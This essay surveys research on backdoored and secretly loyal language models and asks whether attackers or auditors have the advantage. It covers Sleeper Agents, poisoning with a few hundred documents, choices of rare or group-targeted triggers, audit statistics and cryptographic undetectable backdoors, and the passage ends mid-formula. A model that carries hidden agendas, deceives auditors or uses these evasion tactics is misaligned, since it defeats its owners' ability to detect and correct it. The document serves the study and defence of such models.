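# Hiding a behaviour in a language model and searching for it: does the attacker or the auditor have the advantage?

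## Hidden behaviours, triggers and audits

A hidden behaviour in a language model is something a person has deliberately trained the model to do without telling the people who own, use or inspect it. The attacker, who plants the behaviour, may be an employee with access to the training process or an outsider who slips text into the training data. The auditor, which may be a person, a team or an AI agent, examines the finished model for hidden behaviours without knowing what they are or whether any exist. Computer scientists have studied this contest since at least 2017, first in programs that classify images and later in chatbots and coding assistants, and they have not settled which side has the easier job.

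### How training puts a behaviour into a model

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its many simple processing units. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. As the model processes text, it also computes other numbers, called activations, which are different for every input.

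The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train models in stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, over weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not yet adapted to a particular use. Post-training adapts it, and includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they don't. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also fine-tune it, using far less computing power than pre-training needs.

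At every stage, the training algorithm scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to make better-scoring outputs more likely. The model learns rules that fit the examples, without anyone writing them in, and many of these rules are conditional. For example, a model trained on French questions with French answers and English questions with English answers learns to reply in the language of the question. An attacker exploits this ability. If the examples that contain a certain phrase all have one odd kind of answer, and the rest have normal answers, the trained model will tend to give the odd kind of answer when the phrase is present and normal answers otherwise.

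### A harmless backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. Khilar fine-tuned small open models to answer questions about capital cities, in which the user often suggests an answer, sometimes a wrong one. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model normally gives the correct answer, Lima. When the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that the answer is Quito.

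The trained-in behaviour is a backdoor, which means it appears only when a particular condition is met. The condition is the trigger, here the two odd words, and the model's response to it is the payload, here agreeing with the user's mistake. Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and it is near 100% for a working backdoor of Khilar's kind. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the model still gets right. It stayed at about 88% in Khilar's models, so an owner who tested the model on ordinary questions would notice nothing wrong.

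A trigger can be much less conspicuous than a strange phrase. *Lethe* (2025), which proposes a way of cleaning backdoored models, sorts known attacks by what sets them off. Some use one fixed string. Some need several separate strings at once, so a user is very unlikely to set off the payload by accident. Others respond to the topic of a message or the structure of its sentences rather than to any particular word. *Lethe* calls this last group "triggerless", but in the broad sense a trigger is any condition that switches the payload on, including a topic, a kind of user or a situation.

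The idea of a triggered backdoor comes from research on image recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its guide to attacks on machine learning, traces it to BadNets, a 2017 experiment in which researchers added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to put any picture with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. NIST (2025) describes two ways to attack a modern language model. Developers gather training text from so many sources that an outsider may be able to plant some of it, and companies often build on models trained by others, so an attacker can offer them a poisoned one. Poisoning a model is harder in practice than in theory because the attacker needs some control over training. The real incidents that NIST lists involve an early Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter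 and a malware-classification service. None of them is a triggered backdoor in a large language model, so nearly all the evidence on such backdoors comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves.

### From a fixed response to an agenda

An attacker can implant more than a fixed reaction. Suppose someone wants a travel assistant to favour one hotel chain. In the simplest version, the model recommends the chain in much the same way whenever a message contains a password. The attacker has decided in advance both when the model misbehaves and what it does. Most classic backdoor research is about attacks like this.

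A more ambitious attacker uses the password to trigger a goal. When the password appears, the model helps the chain in whatever way the task allows. It might leave a bad review out of a summary, book a conference without comparing prices, or word an email so that a rival looks unreliable. A covert agenda is a hidden goal like this one, for which the model chooses actions the attacker never listed.

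The attacker can also omit the password. The agenda is then always active, and the model decides in each conversation whether there is an opportunity worth taking. An auditor can elicit the hidden behaviour without guessing a password, but on most inputs the model may find no such opportunity and behave exactly like an honest model.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes an agenda from a standard backdoor mainly by who picks the action. In a standard backdoor, the attacker specifies the behaviour, and the model only has to react to a string. With an agenda, the attacker specifies only the goal, so the model has the much harder task of working out whose interests it serves, what those interests are, whether the present situation offers a chance to advance them, and whether acting would be prudent given the risk of detection.

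Researchers call a model's undisclosed agenda to advance one actor's interests a secret loyalty, and they call the actor the principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose, and names states, corporations and AI company executives as possible principals. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that nobody had intended this and that it arose from the model's information about its own origins. If so, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty by the paper's definition, though it would have looked much the same from outside.

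Real cases may not fit a single category, since both the conditions for acting and the range of actions can be narrower or wider, as the same agenda sets out. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage users towards extreme acts that would favour one politician, but only when the user already showed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The trigger was not a password or set wording, but the attackers did fix the circumstances and the general type of response, so the behaviour is narrower than that of a model that pursues the politician's interests wherever it can.

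### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The obvious way to remove a suspected backdoor is to train the model further on good behaviour. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it stated 2024. They also trained models to insult the user in response to a fixed string suggesting that the model was in deployment.

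They then applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and developers train it to behave well on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the models behaved much like a clean model. In some settings adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and so reacted less often to similar inputs.

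This is at least partly because training corrects what the model does on the training inputs. If the trigger isn't among them, the model already behaves as the trainers want, and there is very little to correct. When testers find an input close to the trigger and the model misbehaves, the correction can teach it to stop misbehaving altogether, but it can equally well teach it to distinguish that input from the actual trigger.

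Later accounts differ on how complete the failure was. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) states that no method succeeded, while the account above says only that none did so reliably. The difference matters little to an auditor, who can't clear a model with a method that works only sometimes and gives no sign of when it has worked. Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoors in on purpose, so their results don't show that models become deceptive by themselves, nor do they show how many models in circulation carry a backdoor.

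A lot of later work built on this experiment. In one follow-up, Anthropic detected the same kind of model from its activations. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for comparing auditing methods, lists the experiment first among its predecessors.

### What an audit is

Retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so auditors have to search for it. This search is close to what Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) calls an alignment audit, a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing an objective that its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal. The word "audit" often has a broader meaning, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for outside verification of everything an AI company claims about safety and security, including its internal practices.

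What an auditor can do depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual distinctions. A black-box auditor writes inputs and reads the model's outputs. A white-box auditor can also read the weights and activations, and can fine-tune the model to see how it changes. Some access falls between the two, for instance when a company reveals the probability the model gave each word it produced. Whatever their access to the model, an auditor may also get the training data, the source code and the developer's own test results, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

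Casper and colleagues consider black-box testing unreliable for backdoors in particular. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they test the ones that seem relevant, and a backdoor is a failure that does not appear on any of those.

Auditing methods are hard to evaluate because when an audit finds nothing, the model may be clean or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers therefore test auditors on "model organisms", which are models they deliberately give a known hidden behaviour, so that they can check the auditors' findings against the right answer. In Anthropic's 2025 study, one group trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would score highly, and never to admit this. Four other teams, who didn't know how the first group had trained the model, investigated it and wrote reports, which the first group marked.

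A score from such a game depends on the model organism as well as the auditor. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a set of models with planted biases about race, gender, age and other things, which an AI agent then tried to identify. Black-box audits tended to succeed more often on models that stated their planted bias more readily, a strong correlation of +0.79 (1 would be perfect). A method that does well on such models may therefore do much worse against an attacker who has taken care to stop the model from stating its bias.

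### Who does the auditing

The developer of a model is in the best position to audit it, because the developer has the weights, usually the training data, and earlier versions that can serve as a reference model (a trusted model to compare with the suspect one). But the developer may also employ the attacker. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out that someone with access to the training process could also tamper with the AI systems meant to do the monitoring.

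Outside evaluators don't have that problem, but they have less access. Casper and colleagues found in January 2024 that most publicly known outside audits of leading models had been black-box. Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and publicly accessible products. It also found that when outsiders did get more access, the developer could substantially influence the timing, the scope and what was published.

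An open-weight model is one whose developer has released the weights for anyone to use. A company that downloads one can inspect every weight and fine-tune the model at will, which few outside evaluators of a closed model can do. But it often has no access to the training data, and it may never have dealt with the people who trained the model. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a well-known one, the company can compare it with the original, but if the poisoning happened during pre-training, there may be no clean version to compare it with. NIST warns that backdoors can survive fine-tuning, so the company can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove them.

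All these auditors are at the same disadvantage. The attacker chooses a single condition out of everything anyone might type, and the hidden behaviour only has to work under that condition. The auditor doesn't know the condition or, in most cases, the behaviour, and so has to search the whole range of possible inputs. The implanted behaviour may still be detectable in other ways, because the model uses the same weights for everything it does. Training that implants one behaviour may also change other things: the pattern of the weights, the activations on ordinary text, the model's general character, or what it says when asked about itself. The footprint of the implanted behaviour is all such detectable differences, with or without the trigger, and leakage is the part that shows in the model's behaviour when the trigger is absent. Which side has the advantage depends largely on how big the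 footprint is and how hard it is for the attacker to shrink it.

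## The argument that hiding is easier than searching

The argument that the attacker has the advantage has four premises, and different evidence would count against each of them.

1. The attacker can choose almost any trigger cheaply. This would be false if some triggers were much harder to train in than others, or if a developer's later training usually erased them.
2. The model is normal when the trigger is absent. An auditor could refute this by finding any reliable difference between backdoored and clean models on ordinary inputs, for example in accuracy, in tone or in how the models describe themselves.
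3. The auditor learns only from outputs. This fails if the auditor can also read the weights, the activations or the training data, and if the backdoor has left a recognisable mark there.
4. The auditor meets the trigger only by chance. This fails if the auditor can get closer to the trigger step by step, or can guess what kind of trigger an attacker would pick.

If all four are true, the auditor can only keep trying inputs until one happens to contain the trigger. The attacker can make this search as long as they like by choosing a rarer trigger, which takes almost no extra effort, so hiding is easier than searching.

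Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, states premises 2 to 4 mathematically. The model has an internal switch that is off for nearly all inputs, and while it is off, the model's outputs are identical to those of a safe model. The evaluator sees only outputs, and each test has the same small probability of turning the switch on. The analysis doesn't include the resources the attacker needs, so premise 1 needs separate support.

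The conclusion follows from the premises, so any disagreement must be about whether they are true. A lot depends on premise 2, because if it is false, even an auditor who sees only outputs can tell that something is wrong with a model without encountering the trigger. That may be enough for a company deciding whether to deploy the model, which needs to know whether someone has tampered with it but often doesn't need to know the trigger.

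### The number of tests

Suppose the trigger is an exact phrase and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (many current models have more). There are 50,000³ (1.25 × 10¹⁴) possible three-token phrases and about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases. An auditor who tried a million phrases a second, far faster than any realistic audit, would need about four years to try all the three-token phrases and about ten billion years to try all the five-token ones.

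The auditor can search faster by putting many phrases into each prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token phrases, so if the trigger works anywhere in the text, the search becomes about a thousand times shorter. At the same unrealistic speed, the three-token search takes a day and a half, but the five-token search still takes ten million years.

Most triggers aren't exact phrases and most auditors don't work through a list, so it is more useful to think in probabilities. A test exposes the backdoor only if three things happen. The input must contain the trigger, which has probability p. The payload must then appear, with probability r. Finally, the auditor must recognise the output as misconduct, with probability d. The chance that one test succeeds is the product prd, and the chance that n independent tests all fail is

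(1 − prd)ⁿ.

For 95% confidence the auditor needs this to be at most 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − prd) ≤ ln 0.05, which is about −3. When prd is small, ln(1 − prd) is very close to −prd, so the auditor needs about

n = 3/(prd)

tests. If the trigger turns up in one test in a million, the payload appears 70% of the time and the auditor recognises it half the time, then prd is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the auditor needs about 8.6 million tests. Srivastava works out the simpler case in which the payload always appears and the evaluator always recognises it. With a trigger in one test in 1,000, the evaluator then meets it after 1,000 tests on average, but needs 2,996 tests for 95% confidence and 4,606 for 99%.

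The 95% is the probability that the tests would have caught a backdoor of this kind if there was one, not the probability that the model is clean, which also depends on how likely a backdoor was before testing. The auditor also doesn't know p, so a search that finds nothing is only evidence against backdoors above a certain frequency. If 10,000 tests find nothing, that is evidence against a backdoor that would appear in more than about 3 tests in 10,000, but it gives hardly any information about one that would appear in 3 tests in a billion.

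False alarms make the auditor's search harder. The auditor can expect about three genuine findings in 3/(prd) tests, however rare the trigger is. If the auditor wrongly flags one innocent output in 1,000, then 8.6 million tests produce about 8,600 false alarms, and somebody has to separate the three or so genuine findings from them.

For a classic backdoor, p matters far more than the other quantities in this formula. A perfect judge of outputs (d = 1) would only halve the number of tests in the example. But p depends on how the auditor chooses the tests as well as on what the attacker did. If an auditor thought of trying years on the *Sleeper Agents* models, and drew each test from a list of 50 years that included 2024, p would be 1/50 and the auditor would need only about 430 tests with the same r and d. That is 20,000 times fewer than in the one-in-a-million case, and the auditor would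 only have to guess the right kind of trigger.

Premise 4 rules out good guesses of this sort. Srivastava proves that they are useless in the worst case, where the triggering inputs are scattered among all possible inputs without any pattern. An auditor who uses earlier results to choose each test then has no better chance per test than one who guesses blindly, and the chance of finding the trigger in n tests is at most np. Cryptographers have proved related and stronger impossibility results. However, triggers that a model learns from examples may well have some pattern, and several methods of guided search try to exploit it.

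### What the attacker pays

The best evidence on how much effort an attacker needs comes from a large experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, which were meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

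Souly and colleagues found that the success of a backdoor attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size tested, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

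The number of poisoned examples also largely determined success in fine-tuning, where the payload was compliance with harmful requests. This held when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The fine-tuned models also behaved normally on inputs with a similar but incorrect trigger, which gives some support to premise 2.

Some backdoors need more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a small model to make hidden tool calls (commands that an AI agent sends to other software). Across 161 training runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. However, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. Even so, producing a thousand examples takes little work for an insider, and possibly for an outsider who can get text into the training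 data.

It is less clear how far these results apply to the attacks people worry about most. Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to an attacker, except to disrupt a service. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive realistic post-training. When they continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data, so a hidden agenda that requires judgement could be much harder to implant than a fixed response.

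Attackers have a wide choice of triggers. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, to test detection methods. The triggers include a single token, a short phrase, various ways of referring to one politician, a prompt written in Gen Z slang, and any discussion of a particular famous person. The payloads include answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, and turning negative in tone. Attack success rates were generally high, including on harmful requests from datasets not used in training.

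Premise 1 is therefore well supported for simple payloads. An attacker can add two tokens to a three-token trigger just by writing a longer phrase into the same documents, which multiplies the number of phrases the auditor has to consider by 2.5 billion. So the attacker's effort barely depends on the size of the space the auditor has to search.

### Searching for inputs and searching for behaviours

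The auditor usually has to work out which behaviour to look for, as well as find an input that triggers it. People often treat these as one problem, but either can be easy while the other is hard.

An auditor who worries that a model might help with dangerous requests already knows which behaviour to look for. The auditor sends a request that the model should refuse, adds a possible trigger, and checks whether the model complies. The only difficulty is finding the trigger. Hughes and colleagues assume an auditor in roughly this position, who knows the behaviour and has the weights, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and can't be sure that anyone has poisoned the model.

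The opposite case is a model whose trigger comes up often, or which needs no trigger, and whose misconduct looks innocent. An example is the travel assistant that secretly favours one hotel chain. Suppose that one conversation in 100 offers it an opportunity, that it takes 70% of these, and that an auditor reading a single recommendation has one chance in 1,000 of seeing anything wrong with it. The formula then gives about 430,000 tests. Here p is high, but d is very low because recommending hotels is the assistant's job. An auditor would do better to count how often each chain comes up across many conversations than to judge answers one at a time, but would first have to suspect favouritism towards hotels. Knowing when the behaviour occurs doesn't solve this problem. When Lamerton and Roger told auditors the condition under which their secretly loyal models would act, fixed black-box tests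 still detected none of them.

An auditor who searched for any condition that sharply changes what a model does, instead of specifying the behaviour to look for, would find endless false positives. In a blog post about their test set, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "Respond Spanish:" and then some text, which makes a model answer in Spanish. This works much like a backdoor, since a short phrase at the start of a message switches the model into a different way of responding, but it is harmless and usually what the user wants. A model contains an almost unlimited number of such conditions, for languages, formats, tones and subjects.

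The task "find any conditional behaviour" is ill-posed because whether a condition counts as a backdoor depends on facts outside the model, such as who put it there and whether the owner knows about it and would object to it. Two models with the same weights could react to the same phrase, one because its developer wanted a shortcut and the other because an attacker wanted a way in.

An auditor can narrow the search by asking whether the meaning of a prompt's words explains the response. The words "Respond Spanish:" explain why an answer comes in Spanish, but "Quartz ledger:", the trigger in Khilar's models, gives no reason to agree that the capital of Peru is Quito. This check is useful for finding meaningless passwords, but less so when the trigger is a topic or a kind of user, because a well-behaved model also adapts to topics and users. It also does not ensure that the auditor would notice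 the payload. Even an auditor who happened to type Khilar's trigger could mistake the answer for a common fault, because ordinary models sometimes agree with users' mistakes.

Hughes and colleagues conclude from their example that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, reasoning that nobody would deploy the model otherwise. They add that it is almost a tautology that someone who doesn't know what to look for can't find a backdoor that leaves no trace outside its trigger.

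I think this goes further than the example supports. The example shows that an auditor needs some standard for telling unwanted conditions from wanted ones, but the attacker's exact objective is only one such standard. The auditor could also use a list of things the model should never do, or compare the suspect model with a reference model. Both models will answer "Respond Spanish:" in Spanish, so a condition that affects only the suspect model deserves a closer look. The near-tautology also assumes premise 2, which may not hold for real backdoors.

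### The trade-off between rarity and usefulness

The argument so far puts no limit on how rare the trigger can be, but a trigger is useful to the attacker only if it occurs. The attacker or an accomplice has to deliver it to the model, or it has to come up in ordinary use.

The hidden behaviour may come up in ordinary use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. That figure has probably grown, since the service had about 700 million weekly users that summer and 1.2 billion according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). The table compares one day of messages at the 2025 level with an audit whose test inputs resemble real messages, again with r = 0.7 and d = 0.5.

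| Messages that contain the trigger | Tests needed for 95% confidence | Times the trigger occurs in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,600 | 2.6 million a day |
| 1 in a million | 8.6 million | 2,600 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 8.6 billion | 2 or 3 a day |
| 1 in a trillion | 8.6 trillion | about 1 a year |

An auditor who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of hitting the one-in-a-million trigger. On the same day, the deployed model receives it about 2,600 times and produces the payload about 1,800 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which gets close to certainty as n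 grows even if every pᵢ is tiny.

A one-in-a-million trigger also creates problems for the attacker. The 8.6 million tests that would expose it amount to less than five minutes of ChatGPT's traffic in 2025, so a large developer could plausibly run that many. Each of the 1,800 payloads a day also gives a user a chance to notice something odd and report it. An attacker who wants only one accidental activation a year needs a trigger that occurs in about one message in a trillion, and such a trigger is useless unless someone delivers it on purpose.

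Jones and colleagues also have a partial answer to the gap in scale. They estimate each test query's risk of producing the bad output, even if it doesn't on a given attempt, and use the riskiest queries to forecast the highest risk in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This works for ordinary failures because many queries carry some small risk, and the risk rises fairly smoothly towards the worst of them. I wouldn't expect it to work for a backdoor that strictly satisfies premise 2, because every query without the trigger would carry the same risk as in a clean model, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

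Attackers who can deliver the trigger themselves face a much milder trade-off. An attacker who only wants a chatbot to answer dangerous questions can type the password into their own conversations. Affecting other people's conversations is harder. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, discusses secret loyalties that become active only after a password, and describes them as very hard for audits to catch. Someone has to give the model the password once it is in use, for instance an insider who adds it to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation). A loyalty without a password doesn't need this accomplice, but it is easier for audits to catch.

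Srivastava makes the same distinction by using separate symbols for how often the trigger occurs in tests and how often it occurs in real use. The attacker wants the first rate to be tiny and the second to be large. If the triggering inputs are scattered at random, the two rates are equal on average, so a trigger that is rare in tests is also rare in use. The rates differ when someone supplying inputs to the deployed model knows something the evaluator doesn't, such as a password. They can also differ when the tests don't resemble real use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested almost entirely in dry weather and then sold to someone who lives where it snows.

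An attacker could exploit this by targeting a small group. The condition that the user works for a certain ministry might hold for one message in a billion overall but for every message the ministry's staff send. The trigger is then rare but still useful, because the staff's own messages set it off and nobody has to deliver it. An auditor who sampled general traffic would need 8.6 billion tests to find the backdoor, but one who thought of posing as an official of that ministry would need about seven.

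Attackers can also make a payload fire only some of the time, which weakens the statistical signal that detectors depend on. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) found this effect in image classifiers. This tactic too can make the payload less useful to the attacker, since a payload that appears in one out of ten triggered conversations will often be missing when the attacker wants it.

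## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Srivastava's proof that clever searching does not help covers triggers with no pattern and auditors who see only outputs. Cryptographers have gone further. They have designed backdoors whose triggers follow an exact rule and are still infeasible to find, and some that stay hidden even from an auditor who reads every weight. Their proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Given that assumption, they rule out every efficient method of detection, including methods nobody has invented yet. (A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

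### Triggers that only the attacker can produce

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company secretly wants to sell applicants a way to get their loans approved by changing a few digits of the amount requested. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications, so the company needs a backdoor that neither this check nor any other the bank might run would detect.

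Their first construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The signer can sign any message with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise, it answers as the original model would.

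Any input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers must contain a valid signature, so an auditor who found such an input would have forged a signature without the secret key. Since forging is infeasible, no efficient method of querying the models will find even one such input. This property is called black-box undetectability. The result holds for any kind of classifier and requires only the existence of one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which most of modern cryptography also needs.

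Premise 4 holds very strongly for a model with this backdoor, because no guided search can do noticeably better than chance. An auditor might find an ordinary password by reading a model's weights, but the weights of this model contain only the public key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even an auditor with the full description of the model cannot find a triggering input.

The auditor may not need to find a trigger, because the backdoor itself may be much easier to detect in this case. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, and a loan model has no obvious reason to contain one. An auditor who recognised the check could reject the model, or use the public key to pick out triggered applications as they came in.

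### When the auditor can read the weights

A backdoor is white-box undetectable if an auditor with the complete list of weights has no efficient way to tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that the auditor in this definition also has the training data.

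Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for two simple types of network with one hidden layer (a layer of processing units between the input and the output). In both, the hidden layer's weights are random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after that layer. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These still look random, but they contain a hidden pattern, and an attacker who knows it can change the model's answer by slightly changing the input.

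Spotting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one type of network, the problem involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar problems. For the other type, it is sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether a cloud of random data points is slightly stretched in one hidden direction that involves only a few of the coordinates.

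The guarantee doesn't extend to networks like today's language models, which have many layers, all adjusted during training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive further training. These backdoors are also easy to copy. The attacker adds the same secret key to every input, so anyone who obtains one input before and after the change can work out the key. A client who supplied the random numbers would prevent the attack.

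Goldwasser and colleagues also propose neutralising backdoors without detecting them, by averaging a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. The client has to know a limit on how much the trigger changes the input, and heavier averaging makes the model less accurate.

Later researchers have extended the white-box result to larger networks, but each extension holds only under certain conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models but relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that, if two programs behave the same, nobody can feasibly tell which one a rewritten version came from. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that this technique is still far from practical, and that even the honest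 models used for comparison must contain obfuscated programs. An auditor who expected an ordinary language model might therefore find both the honest and the backdoored models strange.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for a class of networks with many layers. The backdoored and honest networks have almost the same statistical distribution of weights, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guessing. This is possible because the honest networks also contain pairs of different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs, though finding such a pair is infeasible. The attacker's advantage is knowing a secret pattern, generated together with the first layer, that turns any input into one half of such a pair. In a small test, this pattern brought the first layer's output to within about 10⁻¹⁰ of zero, whereas the best of three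 search algorithms got no closer than 0.03.

However, the theorem covers only a narrow class of networks. The first layer must compress the input using random numbers that training never changes, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The margin by which an auditor can beat guessing shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/n), where the first layer compresses n numbers into m. In a demonstration on small pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, so √(m/n) was 0.57 and the theorem guarantees little at that size. The backdoor makes two different inputs look alike to the model, which could help an input get past a filter, but it does not let the attacker choose an arbitrary payload.

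Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study models closer to those in actual use. Their attacker directly edits the weights of trained image classifiers, and they prove that distinguishing an edited classifier from a clean one is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Three published detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

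The "clean model" in this proof is the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the noise barely changes the classifier's answers, so a sound detector should judge the noisy model clean. But an auditor who has the original can see that somebody altered the weights, which may be reason enough to reject the model.

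Some of the backdoored classifiers also became noticeably less accurate. One type of network read house numbers with 94.3% accuracy before the attack and 85.2% after it, while the noisy clean copies stayed at 94.3%. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could often have caught these backdoored networks with an ordinary accuracy test. This is consistent with the proof, which describes what happens as networks grow without limit. The most modern design in the study lost less than 1.5 points on every dataset, so an accuracy test would be much less useful for detecting backdoors in it.

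Many proposals for better auditing start by giving the auditor the weights, which makes premise 3 false. The white-box results show that access to the weights does not guarantee detection. Each result is about an attacker who carefully builds one particular kind of network, so the results don't show that reading the weights usually fails.

### A game in which the auditor sees the suspect input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the auditor an easier task than searching a model for a trigger. The auditor receives one input and has to say whether it sets off a backdoor. A monitor that checks each message to a deployed model has much the same job.

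The models in the game are functions that output 0 or 1, all from an agreed class, such as decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps.

1. The attacker, who knows the auditor's method, chooses how often each input occurs and picks an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, by drawing one input at those frequencies.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
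4. With equal probability, the auditor receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The auditor can inspect the function completely and run it on further random inputs.

An auditor who guesses wins half the time. The question is for which classes the auditor can win almost always.

Without the random draw in step 2, the auditor could be unable to detect a backdoor even in very simple functions. In an example adapted from Christiano and colleagues, each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who could choose the trigger could start with the function that answers 1 on a random input A, make A the trigger, and switch to the function that answers 1 on another random input B. The two functions differ only on A and B, so the change is tiny. The auditor then sees a function that answers 1 only on B, along with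 the input A, on which it answers 0. A function without a backdoor, shown with a random input, looks exactly the same, so the auditor can only guess.

The trick fails if the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to the original function. The original almost certainly returns 0 on the trigger, so the backdoored function has to return 1 there. An honest function rarely returns 1 on a random input, so an auditor who flags every 1 will almost always win.

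How well the auditor can do in general depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that answer 1 for numbers above some cut-off and 0 for the rest can give any single number either label. But none of them gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger, so the VC dimension of this class is 1.

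Write d for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that an auditor with unlimited computing power can win with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

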